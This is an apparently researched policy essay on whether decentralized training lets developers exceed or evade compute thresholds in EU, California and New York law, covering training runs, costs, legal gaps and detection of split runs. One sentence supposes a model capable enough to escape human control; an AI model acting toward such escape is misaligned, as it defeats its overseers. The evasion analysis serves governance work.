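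This matters for decentralized training because contributors' machines differ and people switch them off. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues ran their experiments on Google's own chips and data-centre network, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The central program would also be a problem for anyone who wants a network that can't be shut down.

### Models too large for one node

Epoch AI's example also leaves out memory requirements. DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 17 H100s, and training needs several times more for gradients and other working data. Anyone with that much hardware is unlikely to connect it to a 60 Mbps home line.

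The alternative is to split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few of the model's layers. It processes the data, passes its intermediate results (called activations) to the node with the next layers, and later receives gradients back from that node. Each node needs only enough memory for its own part, so consumer graphics cards can help train a model that none of them could hold alone.

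Pipelines also become more efficient as models get larger. If each layer is ten times wider, the nodes send ten times as much data but do a hundred times as much computation. Epoch AI calls this the square-cube law and attributes it to the developers of SWARM, a pipeline method for unreliable machines. Pluralis, Alexander Long's company, compressed the activations that nodes send each other by up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. It also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

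Those are still small models. Unlike DiLoCo nodes, the nodes in a pipeline depend on each other at every step, and each time the data passes between nodes, compression can introduce further errors. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a simulator of dispersed training to examine these losses. In its conservative setting, a pipeline of eight stages wastes almost half of its compute through compression alone, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

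### Reinforcement learning

Communication is much less of a problem in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that developers use to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful answers more likely. Most of the work is generating the answers, which machines can do separately, and they only need to send back text.

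In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers need regular copies of the updated model, which take time to arrive. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets these machines keep working with a slightly outdated version. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it learned just as well from answers generated by versions up to four steps old.

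They then used the method on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in runs over two weeks. The training data was 285,000 maths and programming problems. Contributors generated the answers, while a trusted central cluster updated the model. Sending out each new 62-gigabyte version took 14 minutes on average. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, and some of this work could run on consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800.

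Since anyone could join, contributors might have cheated by using a smaller model or stopping early. To guard against this, each submitted a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which trusted machines checked much faster than they could have generated the answers themselves. The network expelled contributors whose work failed the checks.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B in maths and programming. They also aimed to train it to control the length of its reasoning precisely, but the runs were too short for it to learn this.

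This is good evidence that most of the computation in reinforcement learning can run on scattered machines. It is weaker evidence for step 1 as a whole, because the contributors started from a finished model that had been pre-trained elsewhere, and the parameter updates still happened in one place. Prime Intellect also chose to train the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### Pre-training runs so far

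Pre-training is the harder test, and INTELLECT-1 was the first large attempt. Prime Intellect and 30 contributors trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in late 2024. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At most 14 nodes across North America, Europe and Asia took part at once, each with eight H100s.

The nodes trained for 38 minutes between synchronizations. Exchanging updates typically took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States, but almost eight when they were on three continents. The nodes therefore spent 96% of their time computing in the United States and 83% across three continents. Their connections ran at between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, which is slow for a data centre but faster than most home connections. Training continued when nodes joined or left one at a time. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped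 out together, it became unstable, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues went back to a saved copy of the model.

Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, appears to be the largest documented decentralized pre-training run as of December 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Rahman gives its training compute as 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times that of INTELLECT-1.

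Anyone with suitable hardware could participate. A system running on the Bittensor blockchain paid contributors and decided whose updates to include by testing whether each update reduced the model's error on sample data. It accepted at most 20 participants per round, with an average of about 17, and at least 70 took part at some point. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a more powerful chip than the H100, so these were not hobbyists with gaming computers. A full round would use at least 160 B200s.

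Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing. INTELLECT-1, though only a seventh the size, reached 83% across three continents and 96% within the United States.

However, the connection speeds in the report don't fit these times well. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. With 146-fold compression, one update for this model is about 16 gigabits, which would take almost two and a half minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. Each node also had to download updates from up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The numbers fit much better if the limits were in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times faster, but that would mean the nodes had multi-gigabit connections. If the slower speeds are correct, the nodes probably spent closer to 60%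 of their time computing. Training would have been practical either way, but Covenant-72B may not show that it works over the kind of connection most people have.

Lidin and colleagues also tested several models under the same conditions. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. Consilience is Nous Research's decentralized model, tested at the end of its first training run. K2 and the LLaMA-2 models were trained on conventional clusters. The FLOP figures are rule-of-thumb estimates.

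| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
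| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as K2, which had a similar compute budget. It also beats LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, though it does worse on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant AI had access to better training data, so the result doesn't show that decentralized training is more efficient. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and it can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does rule out a very large loss of quality at this scale, unless better data made up for it.

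The other decentralized models did less well. Consilience was trained with about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored no better than guessing on MMLU. In tests by Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 roughly matched Meta's original LLaMA-7B, scoring slightly higher on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B was clearly better than both. All three were trained on the same number of tokens.

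### The cost of adding nodes

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much dispersed training reduces model quality. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight nodes, keeping the amount of data the same. They synchronized the DiLoCo runs every 30 steps and tuned the settings separately for each method.

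With eight nodes, the smallest model's error was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training, and the largest model's was 1.1% higher. A later test trained 10-billion-parameter models on up to four nodes. With four nodes, their error was 0.29% higher than with ordinary training, and with two it was slightly lower. So the penalty grows with the number of nodes but shrinks with the size of the model.

Even these small percentages matter, because a model's error falls so slowly as compute increases that making up the difference takes a lot more compute. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one node to eight hurts the model about as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. It extrapolates this to the equivalent of a sixfold cut at 10,000 nodes. That figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes is equivalent to another 1.5-fold cut, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4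 is about 6.

Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it could be too high or too low. The true penalty might be smaller, because anyone using 10,000 nodes would presumably train a much larger model than those in the experiments. It might also be larger, because the estimate extrapolates from 8 nodes to 10,000, and the averaging could start to fail in ways that don't show up with 8.

A developer could make up for a sixfold penalty with more hardware or more time. But a compute threshold counts the operations a developer performs, regardless of how much they improve the model. A network with this penalty would come under the law at 10^26 FLOP, when its model was only about as good as one that a single cluster could train with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

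### Where the extrapolation begins

Step 1 is already true for the lowest threshold in force. Training Covenant-72B took almost five times the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a language model as general-purpose AI. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 20 times Covenant-72B's total, and the 10^26-operation threshold in the California and New York laws is about 200 times that total.

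Epoch AI argues that existing techniques could close much of this gap. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger. Such a model should also train on eight times as much data, so it would use about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow roughly four times more compute again. Together, these gains would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

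Covenant-72B is a partial test of this prediction. Its developers trained a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, using stronger compression, and the communication was manageable. But they used hardly any more data, so total compute rose eightfold instead of 64-fold. A much longer or larger run is still unproven, and it depends at least as much on finding the hardware as on the connections between nodes.

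Rahman acknowledges that the simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulator extrapolates from these to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman still considers it a robust finding that dispersed training can cross the existing thresholds, but describes the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

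How much this uncertainty matters depends on the kind of network. A few dozen nodes, each with a rack or more of data-centre chips and a fast commercial connection, could probably go well beyond Covenant-72B with existing methods. Bandwidth seems unlikely to stop them before 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects it won't stop even frontier-scale runs. Thousands of home computers, by contrast, would have to split the model between them because of their limited memory, and the largest model that Epoch AI reports anyone training that way has 8 billion parameters.

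## Whether pooled computers can reach the thresholds or the frontier

Step 2 of the futility argument is that people outside a regulator's reach can gather enough hardware. A wealthy company could buy the chips itself and spread them over many sites, but whoever organizes a network of independent contributors has to persuade each one to take part. "Enough" can mean enough to exceed a legal threshold or enough to keep up with the largest AI companies, a target that moves every year.

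### The gap at the end of 2025

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

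Decentralized runs had been growing faster, though. Epoch AI found that they had become 600,000 times larger since 2020 and put their growth at about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. (Spread evenly over five full years, a 600,000-fold increase is closer to 14-fold a year, so 20 may be a little high.) If both trends continued, decentralized runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year. They would close a 1,000-fold gap in

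ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI itself says five and a half.

Epoch AI's article also estimates that the largest active network, which was then training Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. That speed looks about ten times too high. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 nodes each processed about 12 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes, which works out at roughly 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At Epoch AI's speed, the whole run would have taken six days. Epoch AI's later estimate that networks could grow 30-fold to match Folding@home also only makes sense with the lower speed. A frontier data centre was therefore probably more than 3,000 times faster than the largest network.

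### What networks did in 2026

The compute used in the largest decentralized runs has since grown much more slowly than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. No documented decentralized run has used more compute than Covenant-72B in the nine months since. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold than 1,000-fold.

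The table sets Covenant-72B beside some other recent runs. The FLOP figures are rule-of-thumb estimates.

| Run | Date | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | About 17 nodes, each with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
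| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 330 contributor nodes, plus Pluralis's own | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

Orion-100B has the most parameters and used the least compute, so model size alone is a poor guide to progress. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents the run as a test of whether Macrocosmos's system worked at that size. The company stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have taken almost four years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B did.

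Pluralis' training runs have grown quickly from a low base. Pluralis-8B used about 17 times as much compute as Node0-7.5B had eight months earlier. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company followed Pluralis-8B in September 2026 with a 13-billion-parameter model, but this was a systems test on only 62 billion tokens.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started a conventional training run for a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026, using chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that pre-training was due to finish on 1 December. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the hardware as 11 systems of 72 Nvidia chips each and the planned total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That total is more than five times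 the compute of the largest pooled run on record, and it was planned for fewer than 800 chips.

### Who contributes, and what they contribute

Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular picture of strangers lending their home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 330 contributor nodes were mostly consumer GPUs, and that over 40 days nodes joined the network 669 times and left 607 times. The network got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

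Pluralis may still have supplied most of the computing power. A snapshot of the run's public dashboard, taken when 61 nodes were connected, lists 92% of the network's capacity as coming from Pluralis and 8% from outside contributors. The outsiders' share may have grown later, since the network was then processing 122,000 tokens a second and sustained about 170,000 over the run. Even if outsiders supplied all the increase, Pluralis would have provided about two-thirds of the total.

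Home internet speeds also limit the pool. After testing, Avraham and colleagues set the minimum connection speed at 200 Mbps because slower connections failed too often when nodes averaged their parameters. Rahman cites average US speeds of 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads, so a typical American household's uploads would be too slow to qualify.

Covenant-72B avoided the weakness of home computers by using nodes with eight B200 GPUs each. Cruz estimates that renting one node costs about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can afford to join, even though anyone is allowed to. Macrocosmos is a competitor, but the participation figures support the point. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer nodes took part than planned. On average, only 24 nodes submitted work in each round.

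At $50 an hour, the accepted work on Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million. If costs rose in proportion to compute, the same setup would need about $34 million to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and $340 million to reach 10^26. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading decentralized AI startups had raised a total of about $145 million in venture capital. A well-funded network could therefore already afford to reach the EU threshold, but reaching 10^26 would cost more than twice what all of these startups had raised. Cheaper chips and better software will lower these costs.

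A network can also pay contributors in its own cryptocurrency, as Bittensor does, but the supply of hardware then depends on the token's price and the network's politics. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting control over Covenant's part of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token lost at least a fifth of its value, but also that other participants restarted Covenant's projects from the published code, which is a point in favour of decentralization.

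The group that took over announced a trillion-parameter run for late May. In August it released a model with 8.6 billion parameters instead. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the 70-day contest between separately trained versions that produced this model. Participants downloaded the current best version and trained it further on their own machines, and a new version replaced the old one if it made clearly smaller errors.

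### How much hardware people could pool

Existing networks are small, so they may be a poor guide to how large one could become. Epoch AI looked at three much bigger pools of hardware.

The protein-simulation project Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 2020. A training network that kept up this speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and 2024.

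This comparison is generous in assuming that volunteers would sustain a brief peak for more than three months, and that training would use their machines as well as protein simulation did. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to training, because training is a very different kind of work. Folding@home could give each computer its own simulation, whereas training nodes have to keep exchanging data. If training ran at 30% of the speed, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

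It may also be too pessimistic about hardware. Folding@home's 280,000 or so GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors together performed only about as many operations per second as 2,400 H100s, but the same number of volunteers would have much faster machines today.

**Bitcoin** shows how much hardware a network can attract by paying the people who supply it. Epoch AI multiplied the network's total mining capacity by the cost of building each unit, and estimated that its equipment and buildings cost about $30 billion. The same amount would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

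The comparison with Bitcoin applies to the money but not to the machines. Bitcoin's rules also guarantee miners a reward, while a training network has to earn its income from a model that people will pay for. Epoch AI converts the $30 billion at the price of one efficient site, and the same money spread over thousands of small sites would not buy as much useful training. The construction cost comes from IREN, a mining company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which shows that paying for hardware on this scale attracts large businesses as well as hobbyists.

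The third pool is the world's existing AI chips, which Epoch AI put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre had about 300,000 of these, less than 2%. Many of the others could be idle for long periods, though Epoch AI has no figure for how many.

Passing the thresholds would take very little of this stock. An H100 running at 30% of its full speed for 100 days performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take about 3,900 of them, or 0.025% of the world's total, and 10^26 would take about 39,000, or 0.25%. But a few large companies own much of the stock, and they have little reason to lend idle chips to a network meant to compete with them. Epoch AI thinks a decentralized project is unlikely to get more than a fraction of the existing chips.

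### Catching up with the frontier

Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster. If they also trained for longer, they could carry out runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. Epoch AI says the rapid growth could therefore last another three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years.

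A decentralized network would need five years of such growth to catch the frontier. The frontier would itself grow about 3,000-fold in that time, so closing the 1,000-fold gap would require the network to grow about 3 million-fold, far more than the Bitcoin comparison supports. The size of that increase is a stronger reason than the growth rates themselves to accept Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

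Frontier training runs probably can't keep growing at this pace for that long either. After five more years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would need more than 10^30 FLOP. In its earlier article, Epoch AI calculated that a 10-gigawatt cluster, with about as much computing power as all the AI chips then deployed, could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If shortages of power or money stop the growth of the largest companies' runs first, networks could catch up without reaching that scale. The gap could also shrink if governments limit the companies' training runs but cannot limit the networks'.

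### Passing a fixed threshold

A threshold doesn't grow unless somebody changes the law. If C is the compute of the largest run so far, T is the threshold and runs grow g-fold each year, the time needed to reach the threshold is

ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln g.

The table projects growth from Covenant-72B at Epoch AI's 20-fold rate and at the fivefold rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Its lowest limit comes from a proposed international agreement, discussed by Rahman, that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP.

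| Target | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP (proposed ban) | 2 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU systemic risk) | 21 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 208 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| The frontier, growing fivefold a year | 1,000 | 5.0 years | Never |

At fivefold growth, a network would never catch the frontier but would pass every threshold in the table within three and a half years. Decentralized training could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP even if it stays far behind OpenAI.

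These are extrapolations, not forecasts. Counting from March 2026, both rates imply a run of 10^24 FLOP before the end of September, but none had appeared by early December. Counting from December instead gives dates between late 2027 and late 2028 for 10^25, and between autumn 2028 and spring 2030 for 10^26. Records come in jumps because only a few projects are serious. One well-funded attempt could bring the dates forward by a year or more, and another year without a record would push them back again.

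### More access and a moving frontier

A network can also become more capable without using more compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine what happens as training gets cheaper. They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

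performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(investment)).

Both conversions improve over time. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

This has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) first described for training data. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most also get better models. New capabilities tend to appear first in the models of the largest investors and later in those of smaller investors.

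Through the access effect, a network could become as dangerous as the models a threshold was meant to catch while using less compute than the threshold. Suppose raw compute grows fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, and better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. After about 2.1 years, a network would match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in March 2026, using only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI extrapolated for 10,000 nodes, it would take 2.8 years and about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both totals are below the California and New York thresholds.

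The contest model from Bittensor may be an early example. It has about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, but Dendrite Holdings reports that it averages 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has documented the training data or said whether they included benchmark questions, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better methods. The contest also let each participant choose the hardware and the length of training, and the published record gives no total for the compute used, so an official would have trouble applying a threshold based on cumulative compute.

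According to Pilz and colleagues, the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them achieves almost nothing and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues also say that the advantage grows when the leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their algorithmic improvements secret. Large AI companies have historically increased their spending faster, which widens their lead even as older capabilities become cheap.

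### Whether the lead or the capability matters

How worrying this is depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, the lead that companies' models have over a network's model may matter most. If a company with a stronger model can find and repair software flaws before the network's weaker model can exploit them, the network's absolute ability is less of a threat. But the defenders still have to use their head start, and the people running vulnerable software have to install the repairs.

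Biological weapons are a harder case. Pilz and colleagues note that biotechnology may favour the attacker so strongly that even a much better model would not provide a good defence. If a model at some fixed level of capability could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it would still be dangerous after the largest companies had moved far beyond that level. The same applies to a model capable enough to escape human control.

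For now, models trained on pooled computers are not very capable. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Several companies also publish the weights of better models trained in ordinary data centres, so anyone who wants a capable model without safeguards can download one of those. While that continues, decentralized training adds little to the danger, though Kryś and colleagues point out that it would matter more if those companies stopped publishing.

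The case for not worrying about pooled computers is that large companies have far more hardware. Low-communication methods don't reduce the amount of compute needed, and large companies can adopt them too. These companies can also afford the fast memory that, according to Kryś and colleagues, accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. New dangers should therefore appear first inside a handful of companies that a government can identify, test and give orders to, and whatever those companies discover can serve as a warning to everyone else. That oversight would not be pointless even if a network reached the same capability three years later. The largest pooled run got no larger in 2026, which fits this argument well.

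The argument works for rules aimed at the frontier, such as a duty on the leading companies to test their newest models. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available. Kryś and colleagues say that if decentralized AI lags well behind the frontier and people can develop good enough defences, government intervention in it may be unnecessary. Scale helps keep decentralized AI behind the frontier, but it doesn't help people develop those defences.

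It helps much less with a fixed threshold. Legislators could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, which would keep most networks below it and limit the law mostly to companies it can be enforced against. That is reasonable if the threshold was only meant to identify the few most advanced developers. If legislators chose it because models above it might be dangerous in anyone's hands, Ball's objection to raising thresholds would apply. If they left the threshold unchanged, the law would eventually cover networks, but enforcing it would depend on somebody finding them.

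Epoch AI expects improvements in chips and algorithms to keep decentralized models from trailing very far behind the frontier in practice. It also thinks that regulation that relies on training happening in large data centres can't reliably cover models small enough for a decentralized network to train. In December 2026, that meant models trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and every new decentralized training record will raise the figure.

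## Whether dispersing the hardware hides the developer

Step 3 of the futility argument is that regulators cannot detect the people behind a dispersed run, or cannot stop them. A regulator may be able to do one but not the other. Whether the law applies to the run is a separate question. Someone who hides income still owes tax on it, and a developer who hides a training run may still owe the government a safety report.

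### What the law counts

California's SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, defines frontier models and frontier developers by the amount of compute used, without mentioning a building, a cluster or a country. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or *intends to use* the threshold amount of compute. So a developer's duties can begin before a run reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations.

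The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that the EU's cumulative compute total also depends on the computation's purpose, not its location.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), when a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to produce all of those weights counts toward the threshold. A developer using DiLoCo on 20 nodes therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by claiming to have trained 20 separate models, each below it, and merely combined them. The earlier compute also counts when a model starts from existing weights, so dividing a run into successive stages doesn't reset the total.

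Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute it uses to generate private training data, including data it later discards, but not the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers for reinforcement learning took roughly 80% of the computation, so a network that published all its answers might be able to leave most of its compute out of its total.

The legal texts are less clear about who owes the duty when nobody is in charge. Suppose 20 independent contributors split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally. Each performs 6 × 10^24, far below California's threshold, so only someone who organized the whole run clearly fits the definition of a frontier developer. For a run like Covenant-72B, that would be Covenant AI. If nobody organized the run, it could produce a frontier model without anyone meeting that definition.

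The EU has a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies an existing model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the Bittensor contest, each participant continued training the previous winner's model. A long enough contest of this kind could push total training compute past a threshold without any participant adding more than a third.

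These are gaps in the rules for networks. A single developer that splits a training run across many sites still has the duty, although splitting the run changes how hard it is to detect.

### Large companies with several data centres

Epoch AI worked out how a company could distribute a very large training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, using 10 gigawatts of power in total. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would connect the sites in a ring.

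In Epoch AI's design, the sites synchronize after every training step, about once every five seconds, rather than relying on low-communication training. The links between them carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The chips would cost another $150 billion or so.

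Such a project would be technically feasible but extremely hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest site in Epoch AI's scenario would draw 30 times that much power. The company would also need construction permits in several states to lay the cable.

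Epoch AI thinks companies would prefer a single large campus and would split a run only if they couldn't get enough power in one place. Long links can fail, and every extra site needs its own permits and faces its own labour shortages. Scattered sites are also limited to training methods that tolerate slower communication.

The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across multiple locations. A regulator can therefore start with those companies instead of searching for buildings. It can track their chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on which customers rent large amounts of compute. Even if a company kept each site small enough to escape notice, connecting the sites would require a lot of visible cable-laying.

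The cables look like the least dependable of these clues. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed that existing connections between data centres can more or less supply. The links in Epoch AI's design are over a million times faster, though that design is for a model with 6,000 times as many parameters. Nobody has shown that a frontier model could be trained without new cables, but regulators shouldn't count on seeing any.

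Transformer's article also warns that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because machines that generate answers separately do not need huge sites or fast links. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was highly uncertain.

Ownership records are more useful, but they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

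That limit is very high. About 39,000 H100s running for 100 days could reach 10^26 FLOP, so a million similar chips could do 25 such runs at once. The missing chips probably belong to many unrelated owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. Still, the records can't rule out a secret run above the legal thresholds.

A developer could pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP inside one building that satellites might miss, without any dispersed training. Reaching that threshold in 100 days takes only about 3,900 H100s, well below the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably detect a data center. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if an owner were deliberately hiding a facility, nobody could fully rule out even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

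None of this helps OpenAI or Google much, because a regulator already knows that they train frontier models and can ask for their total training compute. The guidelines say that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its provider to recall it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could lie about its total, but many employees would know, and the penalties apply wherever the chips are. Step 3 is therefore false for the companies that train nearly all frontier models today.

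### Customers who divide work among clouds

A less well-known developer could rent chips from several cloud providers and stay within the permitted amount at each. Kryś and colleagues note that low-communication methods make this compute structuring more practical, because less data has to travel between providers.

Suppose a customer performs 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the thresholds in California and New York. But if providers only have to report customers who exceed 10^26, none of the three has to report this one.

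A training run split across one provider's data centres is much easier to catch than one split across several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, calls the single-provider case relatively straightforward because the provider can see all of its infrastructure and customer records. When several providers are involved, the paper recommends a secure way for them to exchange information. This information is commercially sensitive, however, and competitors who share it may run into antitrust law.

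Kryś and colleagues think that monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges, and with what other hardware, might reveal a split training run, but they expect this to be hard unless providers compare what they see. They also say that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

A more optimistic view comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They designed methods to detect runs that a developer has split in sequence, split in parallel or disguised as other work. They conclude that the methods would succeed under these assumptions:

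- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- The providers record basic measurements of each job, such as its hardware, running time and network traffic.
- They verify their customers' identities.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
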